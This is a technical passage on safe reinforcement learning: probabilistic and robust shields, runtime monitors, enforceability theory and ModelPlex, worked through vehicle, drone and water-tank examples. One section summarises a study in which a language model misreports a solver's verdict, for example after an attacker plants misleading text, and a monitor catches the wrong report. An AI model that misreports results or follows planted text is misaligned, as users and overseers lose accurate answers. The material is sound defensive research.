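A shield often cannot give an absolute guarantee. If a sensor can fail at any moment and the designer assumes the worst at every step, the shield may have no safe action left to permit. A *probabilistic shield* instead permits a limited risk, an approach that goes back to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018).

Its model is a Markov decision process, which gives a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for each possible next state $s'$. Let $x_h(s)$ be the *least achievable risk* in state $s$, meaning the probability of a violation within $h$ steps if the agent always chooses the safest action. It equals 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in any other state when no steps remain. Otherwise, the designer calculates it from the risk $r_h(s,a)$ of each action:

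$$r_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s'), \qquad x_h(s) = \min_a r_h(s,a)$$

The shield permits an action if $r_h(s,a) \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a limit that the designer chooses.

If the wind diverts a move with probability 0.05, then over a horizon of one step, flying east from cell 4A has a risk of 1 and flying north has a risk of 0.05. The worst-case calculation classed this cell as dangerous, but a probabilistic shield with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ permits the drone to fly north from it. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, no action meets the limit. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that permits only the least risky actions in such a state. This is sensible, but the limit $\varepsilon$ no longer holds there.

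The horizon $h$ has to be finite because small risks add up. A mishap with a probability of 0.001 per step has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 steps, and that chance approaches 100% as the number of steps grows. Könighofer and colleagues suggest using the mission length or the expected battery life as the horizon.

They tested this kind of shield on a second grid, where the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. Lowering the limit $\varepsilon$ reduced crashes during training. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route, at a relatively high risk of hitting a building. With $\varepsilon = 0$, it took a long detour and earned less reward. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings but slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield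 or with $\varepsilon = 0$.

### Why a limit on each step does not limit the total

Könighofer and colleagues use a chain of four steps to show a weakness of probabilistic shields. At each step, the agent can choose action A, which is always safe, or action B, which causes a violation with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to the next step. The total probability of a violation within the four steps must not exceed 0.1.

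Suppose the agent proposes B at the first step. If it chose A from then on, the risk would be $0.1 + 0.9 \cdot 0 = 0.1$, so the shield permits B. At the second step the calculation is the same, because it counts only future risks and takes the safest future choices for granted. The shield therefore permits B every time. An agent that always takes it has a total risk of

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.344$$

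which is more than three times the limit, although every single decision passed the check.

Forbidding B altogether would solve the problem here, but in general such a strict rule makes the shield block every action in some situations where a safe course exists. A better solution is to track the risk already taken. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by adding a risk budget to the state, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) lets the shield's decision depend on the whole history.

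In the chain, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B and survives, the budget $y$ for the remaining steps must satisfy $0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9 \cdot y \le 0.1$, so $y = 0$ and the shield permits only A from then on. The total risk stays at 0.1, but the shield now blocks B because of an earlier risk that caused no accident. Könighofer and colleagues describe such policies as conservative and hard to compute, and prefer to check each step separately. With separate checks, $\varepsilon$ is not the probability of an accident over the whole mission.

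### The condition in the guarantee

The guarantee of a worst-case shield is a conditional statement. Write $\hat F(s,a)$ for the set of next states that the model allows after action $a$ in state $s$. If the system starts in $W$, and if

$$f(s,a,w) \in \hat F(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \in W,\ a \in \text{Allowed}(s) \text{ and real disturbance } w,$$

then the system never leaves $W$, whatever the controller proposes. The proof takes one line. The shield permits only actions for which every state in $\hat F(s,a)$ lies in $W$, and the true next state is one of them.

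Alshiekh and colleagues require a model to be conservative in this sense, which is a weaker condition than accuracy. For the vehicle, the guarantee is valid as long as the model's braking rate is at or below the true one.

The condition is still hard to meet. Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". In the lecture *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer (2026) calls the availability of an accurate world model the method's central assumption.

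The shield must also have the right state. It can keep a drone out of states marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user must write a function that translates sensor readings into states of the model. An error in that function has the same effect as an error in the dynamics. For example, if the vehicle's rangefinder overstates every distance by 10 m, the shield will brake 10 m too late even if the model has the correct braking rate.

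### Braking at 25 metres

Suppose the designer builds the vehicle's shield with the figure of 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the boundary of the calculated safe set is then 25 m from the wall. The controller is faulty and keeps proposing to roll on. At 60, 50 and 40 m the shield permits this, because all three states are inside the calculated set. At 25 m it replaces the command with full braking. The brakes deliver only 4 m/s², so the vehicle reaches the wall at a speed of

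$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \cdot 4 \cdot 25} = \sqrt{200} \approx 14.1 \text{ m/s}$$

The shield read the correct distance and speed and intervened at the boundary of its safe set, as designed. But the vehicle had passed the true point of no return 1.25 seconds earlier, at 50 m, and the shield had approved every command to keep rolling until it intervened.

The shield cannot recover from the mistake, even though it reads the state at every step. One second after braking starts, the vehicle is 7 m from the wall and moving at 16 m/s. Under the model, it needs 16 m to stop from that speed, so it is now outside the safe set, which the proof rules out. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a predefined response for states outside the safe set, such as braking, landing or taking the safest available action. For the vehicle, this response is full braking, which it is already doing.

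More generally, if the model contains the rate $\hat b$ and the true rate $b$ is lower, the impact speed is

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2b \cdot \frac{v^2}{2\hat b}} = v\sqrt{1 - \frac{b}{\hat b}}$$

Because of the square root, even small errors matter. Brakes 10% weaker than the model predicts lead to an impact at 32% of the original speed, or 6.3 m/s. A 1% shortfall still leads to an impact at 2 m/s.

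A transparent shield has this sensitivity because it intervenes only at the last moment that is safe according to the model, which leaves no room for error. A learning controller can make this worse. It need not learn whatever the shield already enforces, which Könighofer and colleagues list as an advantage, but a controller that has never learned to slow down for walls cannot compensate when the shield brakes too late.

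### A shield for the worst case over a set of models

A designer who doubts the figure of 8 m/s² can instead build a shield that is safe for every model in a set $\mathcal F$. The backward calculation needs only one change, which is that the environment now picks the model as well as the disturbance:

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\,s : \text{for every } a \text{ there are } f' \in \mathcal F \text{ and } w \text{ with } f'(s,a,w) \in D_k\,\}$$

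If the set contains all braking rates from 2 to 8 m/s², the worst case is 2, and the shield brakes at $20^2/(2 \cdot 2) = 100$ m. The true rate of 4 is in the set, so the vehicle stops in time. The shield's guarantee is valid without a correct model, as long as the set is wide enough to include the true rate.

In this version of the game, the environment can pick a different model at every step, so the shield also covers brakes that fade from 8 to 4 m/s² during a single stop. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) say such changes during hard braking are especially challenging for proofs of safety. One can instead assume that a single model from the set is true throughout. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) does this with a finite list of models, and looks for a single policy that reaches its target with probability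 one in each.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the worst-case idea to probabilistic shields. They replace the exact probabilities $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ with a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible ones. Their shield keeps a violation budget, so it limits the total risk and not merely the risk of each step. For an agent that picks one action at a time without randomising, the rule is roughly as follows. If the current budget is $y$, the shield permits action $a$ only if it can assign budgets $y(s')$ to the possible next states such that

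$$\max_{P \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, y(s') \le y$$

Each $y(s')$ must be an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from $s'$ under the worst-case probabilities, and it equals 1 for a violation.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy this shield permits is safe for all models in the set. They also prove the converse, that the shield can permit every policy safe for the whole set. Both proofs hold under technical conditions, and the converse is exact only if the designer calculates the risk bounds exactly. If so, a better algorithm could not make the shield less cautious without making it unsafe for some model in the set, so the designer would need a smaller set.

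### Getting the set from data

A designer who does not know the probabilities can estimate the sets from samples. Suppose someone has tried action B from the four-step chain ten times and seen no violation. If the true probability of a violation is 0.1 per try, the chance of this result is $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$. A shield that uses the observed frequency would class B as harmless and permit it at every step, although taking B all four times has a true total risk of 0.344.

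Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use *Clopper–Pearson intervals*, a standard way to compute the range of probabilities compatible with the observations. For ten trials without a violation, and an error allowance of 5% for this one interval, the upper limit is $1 - 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.31$. This exceeds the budget of 0.1, so the robust shield blocks B. The shield would permit B only after 36 trials without a violation.

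Their experiments cover two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman-like maze, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. Shields that relied on observed frequencies often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently missed the required level of safety. The robust shields met it wherever the researchers could construct them. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence for the robust shields than the measured rates. But the experiments do show that the failure of the simpler shields is a practical problem.

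A designer who cannot collect new samples may still have a record of past runs. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a shield from such a record before the new policy ever runs. They put a margin around each estimated probability:

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the state and action occur together in the record, and $\delta_T$ is the error allowance for one transition. With $\delta_T = 0.001$, the margin is 0.62 after 10 occurrences and 0.06 after 1,000. The shield permits an action only if its risk is acceptable under the worst probabilities within the margins. It ignores past risks to keep the calculation manageable, so the problem of the four-step chain remains.

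They repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks. The benefit was greatest in a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states. In that maze, the average result of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs, for every dataset size. Shields were most useful when data were scarce, because an unshielded learner is then most likely to mistake a dangerous action for a good one.

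### The price of a wider set

A cautious shield restricts the system more as the set grows. The table shows how the minimum braking rate the shield assumes affects the vehicle at 20 m/s.

| Lowest rate in the set | Braking starts at | Highest speed allowed 25 m from the wall | Result if the true rate is 4 m/s² | Result if the true rate is 1.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 20 m/s | hits the wall at 14.1 m/s | hits the wall at 18.0 m/s |
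| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 14.1 m/s | stops in time | hits the wall at 15.8 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 100 m | 10 m/s | stops in time | hits the wall at 10 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 200 m | 7.1 m/s | stops in time | stops in time |

Underestimating the braking rate delays a single stop only modestly. A vehicle that starts 100 m from the wall and drives as fast as the shield permits takes 10 seconds to get there if the shield uses a braking rate of 2 m/s², compared with 7.5 seconds if it uses the true rate of 4 m/s². But in a warehouse where a wall is never more than 25 m ahead, the lower rate would keep the vehicle from ever exceeding 10 m/s, although its brakes would allow 14.1 m/s.

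Koopman and colleagues find the same trade-off in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that engineers can use to prove that a car keeps a safe following distance. If engineers allow for the worst combinations of vehicle condition, road geometry and environment, the car may have much less freedom to act, and in some situations no guarantee is possible.

The learned shields show both effects. Galesloot and colleagues tested their method on a benchmark in which an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice. The policies it produced from small records avoided the holes but never reached the goal. In one maze, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could not construct a robust shield from small samples because the sets were so wide that no policy met the safety requirement. As the samples grew, the sets shrank and the rewards approached those of a shield with the exact probabilities.

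A worst-case shield is a complete solution if physics and testing give the designer a trustworthy bound and the resulting speed is acceptable. The difficulty arises when nobody can justify the only bound that allows an acceptable speed.

### Whether the truth lies in the set

A set estimated from data is easier to defend than a guess, but it can still be wrong. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues construct their sets to contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence. This confidence level accounts for chance in the sampling. If the samples happen to be misleading, the shield is wrong from the start, and every later run relies on the same wrong sets. The confidence level also holds only if the system still behaves as it did during sampling, so it does not cover brakes that wear out afterwards.

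Samples alone cannot show that a transition never happens, either. Brakes that have worked every time so far might still fail on the next press of the pedal. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. Galesloot and colleagues also take the possible transitions as given. These assumptions may well be reasonable for a particular machine, but they come from the designer and not from the data.

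The shield does not test any of this while the system runs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield contains a component they call a controllable monitor, which tracks the remaining budget and how far the trace has progressed towards a bad prefix. It is not a model monitor, because it never compares the observed transitions with the sets $\mathcal P(s,a)$.

Koopman and colleagues propose avoiding a single very wide set by dividing the operating conditions into small domains, each with its own narrower assumptions, so that a car need not drive on a dry road as if it were icy. Their proof of safety assumes that the system has switched to the correct domain for the situation. The designer can also let the set change during operation, by removing models that the observations contradict or by learning the probabilities, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement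 Learning* (2026). Either way, something has to observe how the system actually responds.

With a fixed set, the designer has to choose in advance between too much caution and a guarantee that may not apply. On an icy road where the brakes deliver 1.5 m/s², the shield that assumes at least 2 m/s² starts braking 100 m from the wall and still hits it at 10 m/s. Assuming at least 1 m/s² would cover that road, but not one where the brakes deliver 0.9 m/s². Only a set that includes zero is certain to contain the true braking rate, and a shield for that set would never let the vehicle move towards the wall.

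## The argument that neither device is enough, premise by premise

The case for joining a monitor to a shield has four premises:

1. Preventing a violation requires a claim about what each available action leads to.
2. If the dynamics are unknown, the designer cannot settle that claim before the system runs.
3. Only observation during operation can test the claim.
4. Observation alone does not change what the system does.

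A system that must prevent violations under unknown dynamics therefore needs both a shield, which replaces actions, and a model monitor, which tests the claim those replacements rely on.

### Why prevention requires prediction

The first premise is supported by enforceability theory, the study of which properties a runtime mechanism can impose on a system. Schneider considered mechanisms that can only halt a program. Such a mechanism must accept or reject each run without comparing it with other possible runs. It cannot allow a bad step that later steps might correct, because the program might end first. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that any policy a mechanism can enforce under these conditions is a safety property.

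The reverse does not hold, because a deadline in seconds is a safety property that halting cannot enforce. If the deadline is measured in program steps instead, halting the program also stops the count, so the mechanism can enforce the deadline.

In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied mechanisms with more options. A suppression automaton can skip single actions, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. In a later paper, they showed that edit automata can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. In one of Schneider's examples, a seller must provide every service that a customer has paid for. This is not a safety property, because a missing service could still come later. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back the payment until the seller provides the service, and then releasing both.

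But holding an action back doesn't work if the decision to allow it depends on a response from outside the program. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) quotes an example from Ligatti and colleagues. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it, because no reply comes unless the email is sent. Similarly, a vehicle responds only to a command that reaches the brakes, so a shield can't withhold the command until it has seen the response.

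Khoury and Hallé therefore classify actions by how much control the monitor has over them. The monitor can insert and block some actions, such as opening a file. It can add a delay but cannot remove one that the program causes. It can stop a program from decrypting a file but cannot decrypt the file on its own. It can only observe other events.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) centers on the distinction between events a mechanism can block and events it can only observe. If an event that the mechanism cannot block violates the policy, the mechanism "detects the violation but cannot prevent it". The paper compares a policy that forbids logins for three time units after a failed attempt with one that requires the system to answer every request within three time units. The mechanism can enforce the first because, although it cannot block the failure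 or the passage of time, it can block logins until enough time has passed. It cannot enforce the second. After three units without an answer, the run still complies, but the next tick of the clock violates the policy, and the mechanism cannot block that tick.

Basin and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. A property $P$ is enforceable by halting only if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix that ends in an action the mechanism can block:

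$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i:\; \sigma_{[..i]} \text{ ends in a blockable action and } \forall \beta:\; \sigma_{[..i]}\,\beta \notin P$$

The condition is also sufficient if the empty trace complies and an algorithm can decide whether a given finite trace still has a compliant continuation. Both need to cover only the traces that the designer considers possible.

The vehicle's shield can block commands but not collisions. The bad prefix of "the vehicle never hits the wall" ends with the contact, so the property is not enforceable as stated. The designer has to replace it with a rule about commands, such as "never command the vehicle to roll on if that would take it closer to the wall than $v^2/2\hat b$". A violation of this rule ends in a command to roll on, which the shield can block.

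Schneider observed that a mechanism that enforces a policy also enforces every weaker policy that follows from it. "Never hits the wall" follows from the rule about commands if the brakes deliver at least $\hat b$, but it may not if they are weaker. With $\hat b = 8$ and a true rate of 4, the vehicle can obey the rule and still hit the wall at 14.1 m/s. The shield enforces only the rule, so the designer also needs a claim about the dynamics to conclude that the vehicle never hits the wall.

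### What the designer can settle in advance

The second premise holds only where no trustworthy bound on the dynamics permits an acceptable speed. A designer facing unknown dynamics has no model known to be correct, but a worst-case shield needs only a bound. If the designer can justify one that still lets the vehicle do its job, the argument doesn't apply.

The third premise also needs a restriction, because designers can test a system before putting it into operation. A brake test in an empty car park may be enough if nothing changes between the test and the journey. But the test cannot cover pads that wear out later, a heavier load, or a kind of road the testers did not think of. In those cases, the first evidence comes from the transitions the vehicle produces in operation.

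The shield relies on a claim about every state in its safe set and every action it permits there. A test can refute this claim with one transition that doesn't fit the model, but however many transitions fit, the claim remains unproven for states and actions that have not yet occurred.

The fourth premise follows from the definitions, because the monitor's verdict is not an input to the dynamics.

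With these restrictions, the conclusion holds: when no useful bound can be trusted and the system can change after testing, a justified guarantee requires both a monitor and a shield. A system could still be safe without both. A designer who happened to guess a braking rate of 4 m/s² could build a shield that always stopped the vehicle in time, with no monitor. But nobody would have good reason to rely on that shield, because the designer had no more reason to guess 4 than 8.

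### Two worlds that look the same

Even together, the two devices may not be enough. Suppose that the only road to the vehicle's depot crosses a bridge. Two possible worlds differ only in whether the bridge holds the vehicle or collapses under its weight, and nothing the vehicle can do before crossing reveals which world it is in.

Let $f_1$ be the dynamics with the strong bridge and $f_2$ the dynamics with the weak one. Until the vehicle crosses, any trace is equally likely under both. The monitor and the shield base their outputs on the trace, so they behave identically in the two worlds. Let $p$ be the probability that the vehicle ever crosses. Then:

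$$\Pr_{f_2}(\text{collapse}) = p, \qquad \Pr_{f_1}(\text{never crosses}) = 1 - p$$

The two probabilities add up to 1 for every design. A shield that always permits the crossing destroys the vehicle in the world where the bridge is weak, and one that always forbids it keeps the vehicle from its depot in the world where the bridge is sound. A shield that decides at random only splits the risk between these two failures.

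Adding a model monitor leaves both equations unchanged. If the shield's model treats a weak bridge as strong, the monitor reports no problem until the bridge collapses, when its alarm is correct but useless for this vehicle. An estimate of how many bridges modelled as strong are actually weak would help the designer decide whether to accept the risk, but the vehicle would still face that risk each time it crossed a bridge for the first time.

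The same reasoning explains why Könighofer and colleagues concluded that nobody can guarantee safety even for the first step when the dynamics are fully unknown. Any action might then be unsafe, including standing still.

Now suppose the weak bridge sags by several centimetres when the front wheels roll onto it, but doesn't collapse until the rear wheels follow. The two worlds now produce different observations while the vehicle can still reverse. A model monitor can compare the measured sag with the expected sag, and the shield can then block the rest of the crossing. A monitor alone would report the sag while the controller drove on. A shield with a fixed model would have to approve or forbid the whole crossing in advance.

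The pair therefore needs an *early sign*, an observation that distinguishes the dangerous world from the harmless one while there is still time to prevent the harm. Weak brakes can provide this sign if the vehicle first brakes 200 m from the wall, where it still has plenty of room to stop, but a brake line that works perfectly until it bursts gives no warning.

### Learning from harm

Without an early sign, a system can learn that an action is dangerous only by experiencing the harm. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study how much harm this learning requires. Their learner has no model of the environment, only a signal that is 1 when damage occurs and 0 otherwise. They accept that unsafe events during training are unavoidable in this setting and look for ways to limit them.

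In the simplest case, the learner chooses among several machines, and machine $a$ causes damage with probability $\mu_a$ each time the learner uses it. The learner discards a machine as soon as it causes damage. It never discards a safe machine this way, and it eventually finds all the unsafe ones. Castellano and colleagues measure *exposure*, the number of times that the learner uses an unsafe machine, whether or not damage results. Its expected value is at most

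$$\sum_{a \text{ unsafe}} \frac{1}{\mu_a}$$

A machine appears safe for longer when the harm it causes is rarer. If it causes damage once in ten uses, the first damage takes 10 uses on average to appear, compared with 1,000 if it causes damage once in a thousand uses.

Each unsafe machine causes damage only once before the learner discards it. That is an excellent result if the damage is a scratched part, but if the vehicle is lost, the learner does not survive to use what it has learned.

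Learning takes longer if the designer tolerates some damage, because a single event no longer shows that a machine is unsafe. The learner then needs a statistical test to distinguish machines with a damage rate above $\mu$ from those with a rate of at most $\mu - \varepsilon$. If the test may wrongly discard a machine of the second kind with probability at most $\alpha$, the expected number of uses before it identifies an unsafe machine is at most

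$$1 + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mu \ln\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu+\varepsilon}}$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is about 146 uses. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.01 raises it to about 224. A designer who wants to keep more of the safe machines must therefore accept more exposure to unsafe ones.

Harm may also come long after the action that made it possible. Castellano and colleagues define the *lag* $L$ as the largest number of steps the learner may have to wait to see the potential damage from an unsafe action. Their learner marks an action in a given state as unsafe if damage follows immediately, or if the action leads to a state where every action is already marked. This resembles the backward calculation that produces a shield, but it uses accidents in place of a model. In the vehicle example, after the first crash, the learner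 marks only the last command before contact. It can mark an earlier command only after it has marked every command in the state that follows, so it needs many crashes to work back to 50 m.

For a system with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, in which every possible transition has probability at least $\rho$, the expected number of trials until the learner has found every unsafe pair of state and action is at most

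$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\ln(|S||A|+1)$$

With 100 states, 4 actions and $\rho = 0.1$, the bound is about 24,000 trials without lag and about 240,000 with a lag of nine steps. Castellano and colleagues describe the bound as loose, so the real numbers may be much lower. However, it assumes that the learner can try any action in any state at any time. That is possible in a simulator, but a real vehicle would first have to drive to each state.

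### Which dangerous actions matter

A system does not need to learn about every dangerous action. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) describes a shield that, whenever it can, executes the permitted action closest to the one a given controller proposed. Such a shield can contain many errors that never affect which action it executes.

Suppose the vehicle is 59.5 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the shield chooses a braking rate once per second. The true maximum braking rate is 4 m/s². To keep the collision avoidable, the vehicle has to brake at 2 m/s² or more during the next second. The controller proposes 1.5, and the shield chooses the permitted rate closest to that proposal. If the shield wrongly permitted 1.7, it would choose a rate that leads to a collision. If it wrongly permitted 0.5 but correctly blocked everything from 1 up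 to but not including 2, it would choose 2, which is closer to 1.5 than 0.5 is, and the error would do no harm.

The rates from 1 up to 2 belong to what Massiani and colleagues call the *critical set*. In a state where failure is still avoidable, an action is in this set if it makes failure inevitable and is at least as close to the controller's proposal as the best safe action is. They prove that a shield that permits the best safe actions will choose them in every such state if and only if it excludes the whole critical set. The shield can permit any other dangerous action and still choose the best safe one.

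They tested the idea on a simulated craft whose state and action are each a single number. The learner started with a cautious estimate of which actions were safe, and followed the controller as far as the estimate allowed. Over 20 episodes it collected 196 samples and failed four times, the last time in episode 15. Its final estimate left out 43% of the safe pairs of state and action, but the actions it chose differed from the best safe ones by an average of 2% of the action range, and by at most 10%.

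These savings depend on the controller. When Massiani and colleagues replaced it with one that picked actions at random, every dangerous action in a state where failure was still avoidable became critical. The learner then had to map the entire boundary between safe and dangerous actions.

The theorem reduces the amount to learn but doesn't solve the problem of the two bridges. Critical actions are the dangerous ones that the system will try unless the shield excludes them, and this learner tries them until the shield does. The learner probably failed so rarely because it modelled the boundary with a Gaussian process, which applies the result of each sample to similar states and actions. That works if similar actions have similar consequences, which is an assumption about the dynamics. Proofs that a system can learn without any harm also rest on such assumptions.

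### Whether the shield already contains a monitor

A shield reads the state and keeps track of past events, so it could be said to contain a monitor. But it uses this information to find the system's position relative to the property, not to test the model. The shield that braked at 25 m kept braking after the vehicle had reached a state that the model ruled out.

A designer can build a comparison between predicted and observed transitions into the same program as the shield. This is consistent with the argument, which requires both functions but not separate programs.

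A monitor can succeed where a shield fails, even though neither has a correct model, because the monitor's task is easier. The shield must predict the effect of braking before the vehicle brakes, while the monitor only has to compare the prediction with the result. If the predicted speed was 12 m/s and the measured speed is 16 m/s, the monitor can detect the mismatch without knowing the true braking rate, or whether the pads, the load or the road caused the difference.

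This advantage disappears if the same error affects both devices. For example, if the rangefinder overstates every distance by 10 m, the monitor doesn't detect the error, because every *change* in the measured distance is still correct and the transitions fit the model. If engineers give the monitor a wider tolerance than the shield to reduce false alarms, errors between the two tolerances also invalidate the shield's guarantee without triggering the alarm. And the monitor has no more information than the shield about a bridge that nobody has crossed.

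### A setting in which detection and enforcement coincide

A recent theorem appears to contradict the argument. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) studies a system in which a language model translates a yes-or-no question into a logical formula. A program called a solver then settles the question by determining whether the formula can be true. The language model reports the result to the user, but it may contradict the solver, for instance because an attacker has planted misleading text.

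Huang and Deng prove that a monitor that catches every wrong report and rejects no correct one exists exactly when an enforcer exists that always delivers the correct answer. To recognise a wrong report, the monitor has to calculate the right answer from the solver's verdict, and the enforcer can deliver that answer in place of the model's. Conversely, anyone with the enforcer can build the monitor by comparing the enforcer's answer with the model's.

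The theorem assumes that the formula captures the question faithfully, the solver's verdict is correct, and the right answer can be computed from the verdict. It also assumes that there are no physical dynamics and that the enforcer can replace the report before the user reads it. The information that reveals an error is therefore enough to correct it. For the vehicle, by contrast, knowing that the correct outcome is "no collision" does not determine which command will achieve it.

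Even in Huang and Deng's setting, a monitor that only flags a wrong answer leaves it in place. The theorem shows that engineers can turn the monitor into an enforcer, but they still have to do so.

### When one device is enough

A shield needs no model monitor if stopping is always safe and takes effect at once. Schneider's mechanism can terminate a program just before it sends a forbidden message, without a model of what the program would have done next. If the vehicle could stop instantly, the shield would not need the braking rate, only the distance the vehicle can travel between two decisions, which is 2 m at 20 m/s with ten decisions per second. Few physical systems meet these conditions, since a car needs distance to stop and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

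If the harm is reversible, a monitor may be enough, provided that someone or something acts on its reports. When a program damages a document, for example, the user can restore an earlier version, so nobody has to predict the damage.

Reversing the harm has to work reliably, though. Basin and colleagues consider a policy that requires a system to respond to any failure by undoing all its previous actions in reverse order before it continues. A second failure during the undoing violates the policy. A mechanism can enforce this policy if it can block failures, but not if it can only observe them, because then it can't stop a second failure from interrupting the repair.

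A shield is also enough if the property concerns only the controller's own actions, as with the login policy and the traffic lights. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* applies the idea to networks of industrial controllers that an attacker may have compromised. The designer specifies the permitted sequence and timing of each controller's actions. An algorithm then produces a mechanism that corrects or suppresses wrong actions, and issues actions itself when the controller fails to issue them properly. The mechanism needs no information about what the attacker has changed, because every action passes through it.

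Such properties may depend on outside events, as long as the violation itself is an action that the mechanism can block. For example, an administrator may withdraw a user's access rights at any time. The mechanism cannot prevent this, but it can observe the change and refuse the user's next request.

Basin and colleagues show that an algorithm can check whether a property is enforceable in this sense if a finite automaton describes the property, although the computation may be very demanding. No algorithm can check this for every property described by a pushdown automaton, which has unlimited memory in the form of a stack.

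A single machine often has requirements of both kinds. In Waga and colleagues' water tank, however the water behaves, a shield can enforce the minimum time between valve changes by counting steps and blocking early commands. But whether the tank overflows depends on how fast the water flows in and whether the closed valve stops it.

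## Testing the model at runtime and falling back when it fails

In the vehicle example, the shield kept using a braking rate of 8 m/s² while the speedometer showed that the brakes delivered 4. A designer can avoid this by deriving both the shield and the model monitor from one explicit model. If an observation contradicts the model, the monitor reports that the shield's guarantee no longer applies, and a fallback controller can take over. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) developed this approach in *ModelPlex* for physical machines controlled by software.

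### Two monitors from one model

ModelPlex starts from a *hybrid program*, a model written as a short program that contains differential equations as well as ordinary commands. The running example is a water tank with capacity $m$. The controller sets the flow $f$, where a negative value means that water leaves the tank, and it runs again after at most $\varepsilon$ seconds. The program repeats two steps:

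1. Choose any flow with $-1 \le f \le (m-x)/\varepsilon$, where $x$ is the current level.
2. Let the level change at the rate $x' = f$ for at most $\varepsilon$ seconds.

The upper limit in the first step is the largest inflow that cannot overflow the tank before the controller runs again. A theorem prover can show that the level always stays between 0 and $m$ if it starts there. In the notation of the logic behind ModelPlex, the proven statement is

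$$\varphi \rightarrow [\alpha^*]\,\psi$$

where $\varphi$ is the starting condition, $\alpha$ is one round of the two steps, the star means any number of rounds, and the brackets mean "after every run". The safety condition $\psi$ is $0 \le x \le m$.

This proof covers only the hybrid program. The software that controls the real tank may differ from it, and the tank's valve may stick. ModelPlex therefore generates one check for the controller and another for the physics.

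The *controller monitor* tests each proposed action against the first step of the program before the action takes effect. Suppose the tank has a capacity of 100 litres and contains 98, and the controller runs every 4 seconds. The monitor accepts any inflow up to 0.5 litres per second. If the controller proposes 0.8, the monitor rejects it and a default action proven safe in the model replaces it, which makes the controller monitor a shield despite its name.

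The *model monitor* tests whether the program could have produced the latest measurements. Write $x$ for the previous level, and $x^+$, $f^+$ and $t^+$ for the new level, the flow and the elapsed time. The transition passes if

$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + f^+t^+, \qquad x \ge 0,\; x^+ \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon$$

With an inflow of 0.25 litres per second, a level of 98 litres should rise to 99 in four seconds. If the sensor shows 99.6, the monitor reports a failure, even though the tank has not overflowed. The monitor also reports a failure if the controller runs late, because the proof relies on both the time limit and the flow equation.

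Engineers can derive these conditions with the theorem prover instead of writing them by hand. They try to prove that at least one run of the model leads from the old measurements to the new ones. This isn't true of all measurements, so the attempt leaves a few arithmetic conditions unproved, and those become the monitor. The difficult reasoning happens before the system runs, and at runtime the computer only evaluates a formula. Mitsch and Platzer evaluate it with interval arithmetic, so rounding errors can cause false alarms but cannot hide a violation.

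### What the safety theorem covers

Let $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the measured states, and let $\chi$ be the condition that the model monitor checks. The central theorem is:

$$\text{if } s_0 \models \varphi \text{ and } (s_i, s_{i+1}) \models \chi \text{ for every } i < n, \text{ then } s_n \models \psi$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". If the model can make every observed transition, then the whole sequence is a run of the model, and the proof shows that all such runs are safe. The theorem requires a valid safety proof for the model and correct measurements of every variable that the model changes. Any other variable that matters to the proof must stay constant, but irrelevant ones, such as the water temperature, may change.

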